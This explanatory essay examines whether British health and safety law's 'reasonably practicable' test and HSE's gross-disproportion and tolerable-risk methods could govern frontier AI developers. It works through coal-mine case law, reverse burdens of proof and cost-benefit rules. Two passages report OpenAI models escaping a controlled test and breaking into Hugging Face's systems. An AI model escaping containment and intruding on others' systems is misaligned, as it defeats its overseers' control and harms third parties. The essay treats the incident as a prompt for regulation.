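# The British "reasonably practicable" test and gross disproportion as standards for AI risk

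## What the test is and why it is proposed for AI

In British health and safety law, an organisation that creates a risk must reduce it as far as is "reasonably practicable". The courts have interpreted that phrase for more than seventy years, and inspectors apply the test to building sites, chemical works and nuclear power stations. Some writers on AI safety now propose applying it to the most capable AI models.

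Suppose a developer is about to release a model and could still add one more safeguard, a second program that reads each request and blocks those that seek help with making a dangerous virus. The safeguard would cost £2 million a year to run, and the developer values the harm it would prevent at £1.5 million a year. Under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the law would not require the safeguard, since its cost exceeds the benefit by a third. The British test probably would require it, because that test excuses the developer only if the cost is far out of proportion to the risk.

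The test requires whoever creates a risk to take each measure that would reduce it, unless the measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The Court of Appeal weighed cost against risk in this way in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, and the word "gross" has been part of the test ever since, although recent reforms in the nuclear sector have put that in doubt.

### The terms

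The statute's wording is "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers and lawyers shorten to SFAIRP. A factory owner has to make a metal press safe so far as is reasonably practicable, so if a £500 guard would keep fingers out of it, the owner fits the guard. The owner is the duty-holder, the person or organisation with the legal duty. The sacrifice is all the money, time and trouble the guard requires, which here means the £500, the afternoon when the press stands idle for the fitting, and the few seconds the guard adds to each later cycle.

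Some risk remains, because a determined worker can still reach round the guard. If the owner has no further measure left that the test would require, the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. SFAIRP describes the duty, and ALARP describes the level of risk left when the duty-holder has met it. British regulators treat the two as the same test. (Some practitioners in Australia, which took over the British wording in 2011, think that they differ.)

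*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced systems of their day. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is an example from late 2026. The paper defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of extremely large-scale harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. A model that enabled a small group to start a pandemic would pose such a risk. A safety case, the paper's subject, is a document that sets out claims and the evidence for them to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator of a nuclear plant writes one to persuade a regulator to let the plant run, and an AI developer might write one to persuade its board or a regulator to let a model go on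 sale.

### Goals in place of rules

Much of the test's wide application comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the statute behind most of the safety law that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, enforces. The Act sets out results for duty-holders to achieve and leaves them to choose the means. Its general duties do not specify, for example, how thick a machine guard must be or how many exits a warehouse needs.

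Of those duties, the ones in sections 2 and 3 matter most here. Section 2 makes every employer responsible for the health, safety and welfare of its employees. Among other things, the employer must provide machinery and ways of working that are, "so far as is reasonably practicable, safe and without risks to health". Section 3, with the same qualification, protects people outside the employer's workforce whom the business might endanger, such as visitors, customers and families living next to a chemical works. Section 6 adds duties for those who design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work, again so far as is reasonably practicable.

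An employer can breach sections 2 and 3 by exposing people to risk, even if no one is hurt. In a prosecution, section 40 requires the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This resembles a safety case, in which, according to Buhl and colleagues, a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

A duty of this kind suits a technology that changes faster than the rules governing it. HSE argues that the Act applies to any technology, including AI, because it sets goals. A detailed rule, by contrast, has to anticipate the hazard. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the blogger oliritchie recalls that the best systems in 2024 could barely search the web on their own, but that by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. A list of required tests written in 2024 could easily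 have missed that danger. A duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable would have covered it without amendment, and would have become more demanding as better safeguards came on the market.

According to Buhl and colleagues, assurance in older industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following specific rules of product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, so a company could follow every rule and still build something dangerous. Safety cases arose as an alternative to these rules.

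The test's flexibility gives discretion first to the duty-holder, who also pays for the safeguard. HSE defends this by arguing that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. That argument works well for a metal press, because the owner, the inspector and the court can all look up what an adequate guard is. They mostly cannot do this for AI, and HSE partly concedes the point when it writes that it wants to reach a stage, "as benchmarks develop", where AI risk is no longer novel. Until then, duty-holders have a goal but few settled examples of how to meet it.

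### How safe is "safe enough"

A safety case needs something like the reasonably practicable test because the claim that a model is "safe enough" can be neither right nor wrong until someone has decided how much safety is enough. Buhl and colleagues treat "safe enough" as interchangeable with "does not pose unacceptable risk", but then "unacceptable" has to be defined instead.

One option is to set a numerical limit on risk. In the specimen safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the developer claims that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer divides this claim into specific dangerous capabilities. For each one, it provides test results, reports from outside experts who tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a forecast of how far users might improve the model after release. All of this must support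 the objective of keeping the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The figure is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

Even if a developer could prove that its model met the numerical objective, the objective would give it no reason to install a cheap filter that would halve the remaining probability. SFAIRP would give it a reason, because the test compares the cost of the next available measure with the risk that measure would remove. However, a developer that has taken every reasonable measure may still have a model whose risk is ten times the objective, and SFAIRP alone would let it proceed. British regulators therefore use both a tolerability limit, which stops the worst activities, and a duty to keep reducing risk below that limit.

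Nobody has yet settled either matter for frontier AI in Britain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety and puts missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company decides what "unsafe" means. According to the Society for Computers & Law, in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the evidence showed that the companies work to different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

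The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. This is slightly at odds with the reasonably practicable test (SFAIRP), under which Parliament states the principle and the duty-holder first judges each measure, with a regulator and perhaps a court checking that judgment afterwards. The test alone would not give the committee what it asked for, but the two approaches can work together if ministers set the outer limits.

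A test of sufficiency does not ensure that the argument for meeting it is sound. Critics of safety cases say they give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and about as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Where the law stands

British safety law already applies to many uses of AI. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in its published approach that an employer whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risk and put controls in place to reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. The controls should also address cyber security threats. HSE had published the core text by the end of 2025, and the current version adds a plan for new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies.

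These uses are mostly industrial. HSE has studied about 250 cases of AI in development or in use, and Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* groups them into four areas: maintenance, health and safety management, control of equipment and process plant, and worker monitoring. If a warehouse company lets a model steer its forklift trucks, the company owes the duty to the people who walk among them, even if another firm trained the model. HSE also polices the safety of AI in machinery and other products for use at work.

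The law is harder to apply to the firm that trained the model. Section 6 covers suppliers of equipment for use at work, which describes a robot arm much better than a general-purpose model that people consult over the internet. Section 3 is worded more broadly. A developer that tests or runs models in Britain is conducting a business there, and the people a dangerous model might injure are mostly not its employees, so someone could argue that the developer already owes them a duty. HSE's published approach does not include this argument or set out any duty for companies that train frontier models. Most leading developers are also headquartered in the United States or China, and the Commons committee regards those developers as beyond British jurisdiction.

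The Joint Committee on Human Rights saw the same pattern across British law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that large developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers, the organisations that use a developer's model in their own work. Deployers often have fewer resources and know less about the risk. The committee's press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adds that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a release they think unacceptable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, depends on developers' consent to do so. HSE's own principle that whoever creates a risk should control it would suggest holding the developer responsible, but the law now places responsibility mostly on the user.

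Danger can arise during a developer's own testing, before any customer is involved, so that there is no user to hold responsible. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act protect health and safety, so they would not cover an intrusion that only compromised computers, or most of the economic damage in Buhl and colleagues' definition of catastrophic risk. Applying the test to frontier AI therefore requires widening both the harm it covers and the list of duty-holders.

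Private law fills part of the gap. In a legal statement of July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded that English courts could adapt the existing law of negligence to harm from AI. Mondaq's *AI Liability* notes that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build products on, could be among those liable, for instance if they have created a "source of danger". But negligence law compensates people after they have been harmed, which is too late for a catastrophe, and the damages might exceed what any company could pay.

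Governments have promised something more direct since 2024. In July of that year the government committed to seeking requirements for the developers of the most powerful models in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) complained that twenty months later there was no bill and no consultation. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". His plans included amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that she could find no new regulatory power, no timetable and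 no obligation on AI developers.

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on the most powerful AI systems, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It is a private member's bill, meaning one that comes from an individual MP. It would ban any AI system able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or evading the human authorities responsible for it, and would restrict the "precursors" from which someone might build one. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of passing without government support. A ban does not involve weighing a risk against the burden of reducing it, so the bill does not need a test of reasonable practicability.

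The government has not introduced its own frontier AI bill. After the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to MPs on 30 November 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a Cabinet committee on AI, a planned international agreement called the Manchester Compact, and the passage of the cyber security bill. It did not mention legislation on frontier model developers.

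Twelve days earlier, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had proposed a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, as one of five measures that would work together, and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The drafters of such a duty will have to decide how far it goes, because no developer of a general-purpose model can guarantee that it will never lead to harm. The 1974 Act limits its general duties with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". Copying those words into an AI bill would probably import the courts' interpretation of them too.

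## How the courts weigh risk against sacrifice

The courts worked out their interpretation in cases about coal mines. Parliament had used "reasonably practicable" in safety statutes since the late nineteenth century, but judges said little until well into the twentieth about whether cost could excuse an employer. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) traces the idea to *Coltness Iron v Sharp*, which reached the House of Lords in 1938. An engineer had taken the guard off a mine machine to repair it, and while he was testing it another worker accidentally put a hand in the moving parts. The trial judge thought a couple of trestles or planks would have kept people away. But the machine was unguarded for only a few minutes, in a place where hardly anyone but the engineer was likely to go, and Lord Atkin considered the time, trouble and expense of any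 other protection "so disproportionate" that the owner had a defence.

The other Law Lords decided the case on a different ground, so Lord Atkin spoke only for himself. Eleven years later the Court of Appeal took up his reasoning.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman who shored up tunnels in a colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The owners had timbered about half of the 400-yard road. The fall came from a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material, in this case a fossilised tree, that does not bind to the rock around it. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident.

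The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by showing that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that there had been no sign of this defect. It said that if it had to prop this road, it would have to prop every road in every mine, even the perfectly safe ones, which would be an impossible burden.

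The widow's lawyers replied that the excuse covered unforeseen accidents and interference by outsiders, not expense, so the court should not hear evidence about the cost of labour and timber. They added that if the court did count the cost of propping every road, it also had to count every miner the props would protect.

The trial judge found for the Board. He held that no inspection could have detected the slant, that there was no special reason to timber this road, and that timbering all of them was not reasonably practicable. The three judges of the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed his decision. They all accepted that disproportionate cost could be an excuse, but the Board had brought almost no evidence on cost and so had not proved that it was disproportionate. According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Board's officials had "never applied their minds"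 to whether they could support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had supports.

Lord Justice Asquith gave the formula that later courts adopted. "Reasonably practicable", he said, is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must put the amount of risk on one scale and the money, time and trouble of averting it on the other. To escape liability, the owner must show a "gross disproportion between them – the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The owner must also do this weighing before the accident. HSE's *Proving the offence*, a guide for its own enforcement staff, still explains the test in nearly the same words. (Lord Atkin had not used the word "gross", and judges came back to the degree of disproportion in *Marshall v Gotham* in 1954 and *Baker v Quantum Clothing* in 2011.)

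### What goes on each scale

Courts rarely do any arithmetic when they weigh risk against sacrifice, although Asquith called the exercise a "computation". Gilles writes that English judges weigh risk and cost "intuitively, qualitatively, verbally, impressionistically". A typical judgment finds that the risk was small, that an accident would have been serious, and that the precaution would have cost a significant but not exorbitant amount, so the employer should have taken it. A judgment for the employer reads almost identically, with "quite small" in place of "small" and "very significant" in place of "significant". A developer can therefore learn from the case law which considerations are relevant, but will have little basis for predicting whether a court would require it to buy a particular safeguard.

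The risk includes how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Asquith did not accept this at first. A few months after *Edwards*, he sat in the Court of Appeal in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, a negligence claim by a mechanic with one good eye who was blinded by a splinter of metal. His employer had not given him goggles. The court held that the employer owed him no more care than it owed a man with two eyes, because his disability made an accident worse but no more likely. The House of Lords unanimously rejected that reasoning, and a majority restored his damages. If Asquith's view had survived, a one in a million chance of a pandemic would weigh no more than a one in a million chance of a cut finger, and the test would be useless for catastrophic risk.

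Foreseeability affects the weight of the risk too. In *R v HTM* (2006) the Court of Appeal held that whether an employer could have foreseen a danger is relevant to how likely the danger was. According to the law firm CMS's note on the case, *Health and Safety at Work Act*, the court took this approach from Lord Goff's speech in *Austin Rover*. But Gilles reads *Edwards* as implying that an owner must show that it could not reasonably have avoided the risk, not merely that it could not have foreseen the particular fall. So a developer could argue that a failure looked very improbable when it released the model, but the argument would only reduce the weight given to the risk.

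The sacrifice that the measure would require goes on the other side of the scale. The duty-holder's wealth doesn't count on either side, so a £2 million safeguard counts as a £2 million sacrifice whether the developer is a start-up with a month's cash left or one of the richest companies in the world. A start-up that can't afford the safeguards the test requires cannot lawfully carry on without them. A rich company does not have to buy a grossly disproportionate safeguard merely because it can easily afford to.

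The judges in *Edwards* disagreed about how much of the Board's business to consider when weighing risk against sacrifice. Lord Justice Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died, and saw no reason why the owners could not have timbered the second half as they had the first. Lord Justice Tucker looked primarily at the part of the mine in question, but was willing to consider the owner's obligations as a whole. Lord Justice Asquith thought the comparison should cover all the roads, since nobody could predict where a glassy slant would occur. He decided against the Board because it had no adequate figures on either basis.

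An AI developer would have the same choice of units and a strong incentive to choose the one that helped it. Suppose a model occasionally gives useful answers to questions about growing dangerous viruses. If the measure is "retrain the model so that it never gives a harmful answer on any subject", the sacrifice is enormous and the developer will probably be excused. If the measure is "block questions about growing these twenty viruses", the sacrifice is small. Singleton's approach is safer for the public here because it stops a duty-holder from avoiding an easy measure by treating it as part of a much more burdensome programme.

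Tucker did offer duty-holders an honest way to use the larger unit. The Board had inherited a mixture of timbered and untimbered roads, and he suggested that it could have defended itself by proving that it had a plan to secure them all, that some areas had priority, and that it could not reasonably have reached this one by the time of the accident. The Board had no such evidence. A developer with a written schedule of safeguards, ordered by risk, might make a similar argument, but it would be weaker than the Board's because the Board inherited its roads all at once, while a developer chooses when to release each model.

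### Absolute, practicable and reasonably practicable duties

British statutes also contain stricter duties. HSE's guide explains that a duty is absolute when a statute says that someone "shall" do something, with no qualifying words. The defendant cannot argue that compliance was difficult or even impossible. In *Coltness*, the mine had to keep dangerous machinery fenced, but nobody could repair or test the machine with its guard on. Without the proviso about reasonable practicability, the owner would have broken the law every time it repaired the machine.

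A duty to act "so far as is practicable" is less strict than an absolute duty, and requires only what is possible in the light of current knowledge and invention. Lord Diplock explained in *Haigh v Charles W Ireland*, a 1970s factory law case, that an occupier under such a duty must take every physically practicable step, however great the expense. Cost becomes relevant when the duty is to do what is "reasonably" practicable.

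The difference would be large for AI. A rule might require developers to prevent their models from giving users dangerous biological information. If the duty were absolute, a developer would be in breach at the first dangerous answer, whatever precautions it had taken. If the duty were to do what is practicable, the developer might have to employ biologists to read every answer before the user saw it, because this is possible, even though it would make the product slow and ruinously expensive. If the duty were to do what is reasonably practicable, the developer might need biologists only for the small share of conversations that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious.

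HSE also distinguishes the reasonably practicable duty from a duty to take "reasonable care", which section 7 of the 1974 Act places on individual employees. A prosecutor who charges an employee under section 7 has to prove that the employee was careless. An employer charged under section 2 or 3 has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. (The European Commission argued that EU law did not allow Britain to qualify employers' duties in this way, and lost in 2007.)

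### Who has to prove what

*Edwards* was a claim for damages, whereas the general duties in the 1974 Act are enforced by prosecution and give injured people no right to sue. According to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*, however, the older civil cases still influence how lawyers understand the phrase. Under the Act, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant exposed people to a risk. Section 40 then requires the defendant to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

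The prosecution does not have to show that anybody came to harm. In 1989 the authorities charged the Science Museum in London after an inspection of its water cooling plant (Hansard, *HC Deb 08 November 1989 vol 159 c636W*, 1989). Two cooling towers contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not established any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in March 1993, holding that "risk" means the possibility of danger. According to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the court said that a test of "actual danger" would cause the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act.

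The prosecution also does not have to say what the defendant did wrong. Shaun Riley died in January 2003 when the dumper truck he was driving overturned and buried him under its load. Investigators never established exactly why. *Proving it in reverse*, by the barristers Horlock and Snarr, describes the question in the resulting case, *R v Chargot* (2008), as whether the prosecution needed to prove only that a risk of injury existed or had to identify the particular acts or omissions behind it. The House of Lords held that proof of the risk was enough. The prosecution must still give the defendant fair notice of the case against it and, according to *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a case note from the solicitors' association LCCSA, must do more than assert that a state of affairs existed.

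CMS's *R v Chargot* reports that, to count, a risk must be "material", meaning one that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against. In *R v Porter*, earlier the same year, a three-year-old had jumped from playground steps, hurt his head and later died in hospital after catching an infection there. A jury convicted the headmaster, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the prosecution must prove a real risk, not a "fanciful or hypothetical" one. Estates Gazette reports that an expert had testified that in 30 years he had never known the authorities to scrutinise such well-built steps under the Act.

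An accident usually helps to prove that the risk was real, as it did in *Chargot*. According to SHP's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008), the court may expect more evidence from the prosecution if nobody has been injured.

The defendant's burden is unusual in criminal law, where a jury that is unsure must ordinarily acquit. Under section 40, a jury that is unsure whether the defendant could have done more must still convict, unless the defendant has shown that it probably could not. Mr Davies, who owned a plant hire firm, challenged this after a reversing digger crushed one of his subcontractors to death. He argued that the section was incompatible with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights unless it required him only to raise some evidence that he could not have done more, which the prosecution would then have to disprove.

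The Court of Appeal accepted in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002) that section 40 interferes with the presumption of innocence, but held that the burden it places on the defendant was "justified, necessary and proportionate". It reasoned first that people who choose to run a business in a regulated field accept the controls that come with it. The prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed a duty and that someone was exposed to risk. After that, the relevant facts should be within the defendant's knowledge. The court was also worried that in complicated cases, which are potentially the most serious, the only people with the relevant expertise might work for the defendant.

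The court also relied on the fact that Mr Davies did not face prison, but in 2008 Parliament introduced sentences of up to two years. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope took the change into account and still found the burden proportionate. He had difficulty with one sentence of the *Davies* judgment, apparently the one suggesting that an unknown cause might make it hard to prove a breach.

Defendants have continued to challenge the rule that they must prove they did what was reasonably practicable. In *R v AH Ltd* (2021), Lord Justice Bean considered a case in which a nursing home resident had died of burns from scalding bath water. The company's lawyer argued that reasonable practicability is part of the offence, so the prosecution should have to prove it, and that HSE now has ample powers to gather the evidence. He added that both sides routinely call experts. These are serious objections because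 they undercut the idea that only the defendant can know what more it could have done. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, mainly because the House of Lords had already approved *Davies*.

In practice, prosecutors don't rely on the burden alone. HSE advises them to present, as part of their main case, evidence of what the defendant could reasonably have done, because they may not get another chance. The same evidence can matter at sentencing, when the court may consider how far short of the standard the defendant fell.

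### From the mine to the model

A developer under the same duty that released a model without comparing its risks with the cost of further safeguards might, like the Board, reach court with no figures and no record that anyone had considered the question. This would not automatically make it guilty. The court in *Davies* said that defendants may prove in any way they can that they did what was reasonably practicable, and a jury judges the matter objectively. A careless developer could therefore still win if, on what it should have known at the time, the cost of the missing safeguard was grossly disproportionate to the risk. But it would have to build that case afterwards, and the prosecutor would ask why it had not made the comparison before release.

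The trial judge in *Edwards* found that inspection could not have revealed the slant, so the mine owner was in much the same position as an AI developer that cannot see where its model will fail. The Board knew that glassy slants existed, and witnesses had seen some in that road, but it could not tell where the next one was. Developers also know that their models have faults. Since OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for example, every developer has known that a model can escape a test, but not which model will do it next or what will set it off. On the reasoning in *Edwards*, being unable to locate a fault does not excuse a developer for failing to guard against it.

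The Board knew what timber props cost and roughly how well they worked, because it already had them in more than half of its roads. AI developers mostly lack a safeguard they understand this well. Props hold up a tunnel wall whether or not there is a fossilised tree behind it. Some AI safeguards, such as a filter on requests or a limit on what a model can reach over the internet, can also be installed without finding the fault first. However, a determined user, unlike rock, will look for a question that the filter misses. The developer can find out what the filter costs quite easily, but often has to guess how much risk it removes.

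This weakens one of the justifications for the reverse burden. The *Davies* court assumed that the defendant would know the facts. A developer does know its own costs, test results and rejected safeguards, which an outside prosecutor would struggle to reconstruct, but it may not know the size of the risk any better than the prosecutor does. If nobody can measure a safeguard's benefit, and the developer therefore cannot show that the cost was grossly disproportionate, the developer loses the case.

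Before the developer has to prove anything, however, the prosecution must prove a material risk beyond reasonable doubt. For the Science Museum's cooling towers, the prosecution could do this with a water sample and settled medical knowledge. To prove that a model exposes the public to a risk of a pandemic, it would need test results and expert witnesses, and the defence could call other experts to say that the danger was hypothetical. If the jury were unsure whether the danger was real, it would have to acquit without considering what the developer could reasonably have done.

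## How British regulators apply the test, with numbers

Inspectors have to apply the test long before any jury does, and the judges gave them almost nothing to calculate with, so HSE developed its own method. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how HSE decides what to demand of an industry, and a companion set of guidelines explains how inspectors should judge whether a particular duty-holder has done enough. Neither document binds the courts. HSE (2025) is reviewing the guidelines, which it has moved to the National Archives, but it does not intend to change the principles behind its bands of tolerable risk.

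### From hazard to measure

The procedure starts with hazards, meaning things that could cause harm. A tank of flammable liquid is a hazard, and the risk is the chance that it will explode and hurt someone. The duty-holder need only consider hazards that could foreseeably cause harm, so the owner of a sound, well-maintained building does not have to plan for its collapse. But HSE expects duty-holders to consider more hazards when the consequences would be extreme. A large chemical works should consider a severe earthquake, even though one is very unlikely in Britain, because it could cause an even greater catastrophe.

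The duty-holder then works out who might be harmed and how, using hypothetical people such as a child who never leaves the house nearest the site. This stops an employer from splitting a dangerous job among a series of short-term workers and then claiming that each ran hardly any risk.

Next the duty-holder lists the measures that might reduce the risk and compares each with the present situation. For a plant that has not been built, it starts from a design known to be reasonably practicable. The judges in *Edwards* disagreed about whether to consider one road or the whole mine, and HSE asks for both. The duty-holder has to look at the whole system first, so that a large risk cannot be hidden by dividing it into smaller ones. If a measure would cost too much across the system, the duty-holder must then consider it for the places where the risk is highest or the work is cheapest.

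Some measures move risk from one person to another. An extractor fan that clears fumes from a workshop may blow them towards the neighbours, and HSE subtracts the neighbours' extra risk from the benefit of the fan. Other measures create a new hazard. Barriers on a scaffold protect passers-by from falling tools, but scaffolders can fall while putting them up. The duty-holder has to control that hazard separately, and should give up the measure if, even with the hazard controlled, it would be more dangerous than the problem it solves.

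Most decisions need no calculation because relevant good practice already shows what is reasonably practicable. Good practice means the established controls and standards that HSE accepts for this purpose, and HSE expects duty-holders to adopt them whatever their own estimates of the risk. For example, a machine needs a guard even if it runs only briefly, so Lord Atkin's point in *Coltness* that the danger lasted only a few minutes would rarely apply. Frontier AI has few such standards so far.

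Cost-benefit analysis, which compares costs and benefits in money terms, is used when good practice does not settle the matter. According to HSE, this happens when no good practice exists, when it is out of date, or when a site combines hazards that nobody foresaw when the standard was written. Even then, a simple comparison is often enough. If several measures pass the test, the duty-holder must choose the measure or combination that leaves the least risk. Inspectors cannot accept a less safe option on the grounds that it is much cheaper.

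### Three bands of risk

HSE also asks how large the whole risk is. Its method for this came out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public from nuclear power stations. He thought the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. HSE published the guidelines in 1988, revised them in 1992, and by 2001 had extended the method to every hazard it regulates.

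The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. An activity in the unacceptable band must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue it. HSE gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen so hard to contain that 1967 regulations banned its manufacture and use. An activity in the tolerable band may continue if the duty-holder assesses the risks properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically. "Tolerable" here means that society will live with a risk for some benefit, provided that someone is controlling it, though individuals may still object.

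In the broadly acceptable band, the risk is so small that inspectors do not usually ask for further measures to reduce it. But the legal duty still applies, so a duty-holder that could remove a tiny risk for a few pounds should do so.

HSE chose this arrangement because it thought no single principle would work everywhere. A pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Fixed limits push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases, which leads to overspending. A rule that everyone must use the most advanced controls would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. The bands combine the three ideas, with a fixed limit at the top, a comparison of costs and benefits below it, and good practice throughout.

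The bands are based on one person's yearly risk of death. HSE sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits rarely matter in practice. About 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and inland fishing died in accidents in 1999/2000, even though this was one of the most dangerous groups of industries.

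Individual risk is a poor guide to disasters. Suppose an AI model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that killed one in a hundred people in Britain. Each person's yearly risk of dying in such a pandemic would be 1 in a million, on the edge of the broadly acceptable band, even though the pandemic would kill nearly 700,000 people.

HSE uses a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and after some improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. HSE applies the criterion to a single major industrial site, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate, and warns that it may not suit risks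 such as a burst dam or a stadium crush.

HSE's criterion would suit a pandemic even less. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the imaginary pandemic would meet the criterion despite killing almost 14,000 times as many people as the accident HSE had in mind. HSE refers readers to techniques for adapting the figure to other numbers of deaths, and anyone who applied the figure to AI would need them.

The bands may soon change in the nuclear industry, where they originated. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, opened a consultation on its safety principles in July 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a review commissioned by the Prime Minister, had recommended that the government define tolerable nuclear risk. According to NIA's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, an expert panel's findings on tolerable risk will feed into the revised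 principles.

### Cost divided by benefit

When a risk is tolerable and good practice does not settle what to do about it, the duty-holder can compare the cost of a measure with its benefit. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* contains a rule for this. The duty-holder may refuse a measure if

**cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm it averts > disproportion factor**

and must otherwise take it. The disproportion factor is the number of times by which the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion becomes gross. For the AI safeguard that costs £2 million a year and averts £1.5 million of harm, the ratio is 1.33. With a factor of 2, the developer would have to install it, and would still have to do so if the price rose to £3 million. With a factor of 10, the developer could refuse only if the safeguard cost more than £15 million a year.

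The duty-holder values the harm by multiplying together the number of people who would be hurt, a sum for each death or injury, and the reduction in the chance of the accident. The sum for a death is called the value of preventing a fatality. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, which it took from the transport department's appraisals of road schemes.

That figure represents what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £1 million to prevent an average of one death among them, though nobody can say whose. The figure is therefore not the value of any particular person's life, or the compensation a court would award for losing it. HSE doubled it for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

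HSE's checklist still gives the value of preventing a death as £1,336,800, a figure from the third quarter of 2003. At that value, the £1.5 million of harm that the AI developer hopes to avert each year is equivalent to a little more than one death. *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016), a study by economists for the nuclear regulator, cites an official figure of £1.59 million for 2009. A calculation made today should use a higher figure, because prices have risen since then and HSE also raises the value as real incomes grow. Industry guides need updating for the same reasons, and UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, revised the value in its *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026).

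The cost side covers what the duty-holder must spend to install and run the measure, less any money it saves. The duty-holder can give less weight to sums further in the future, because people usually prefer to receive benefits early and pay costs late. HSE wants future costs reduced by at least 3.5 per cent for each year of delay, and future safety benefits by no more than 1.5 per cent. HSE argues that the rates should differ because people value safety more as they grow richer. At those rates, £1,000 of safety benefit 25 years from now counts as about £690 today, while £1,000 of cost counts as only about £420. This favours measures whose costs and safety benefits continue for decades.

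### Where the factors come from

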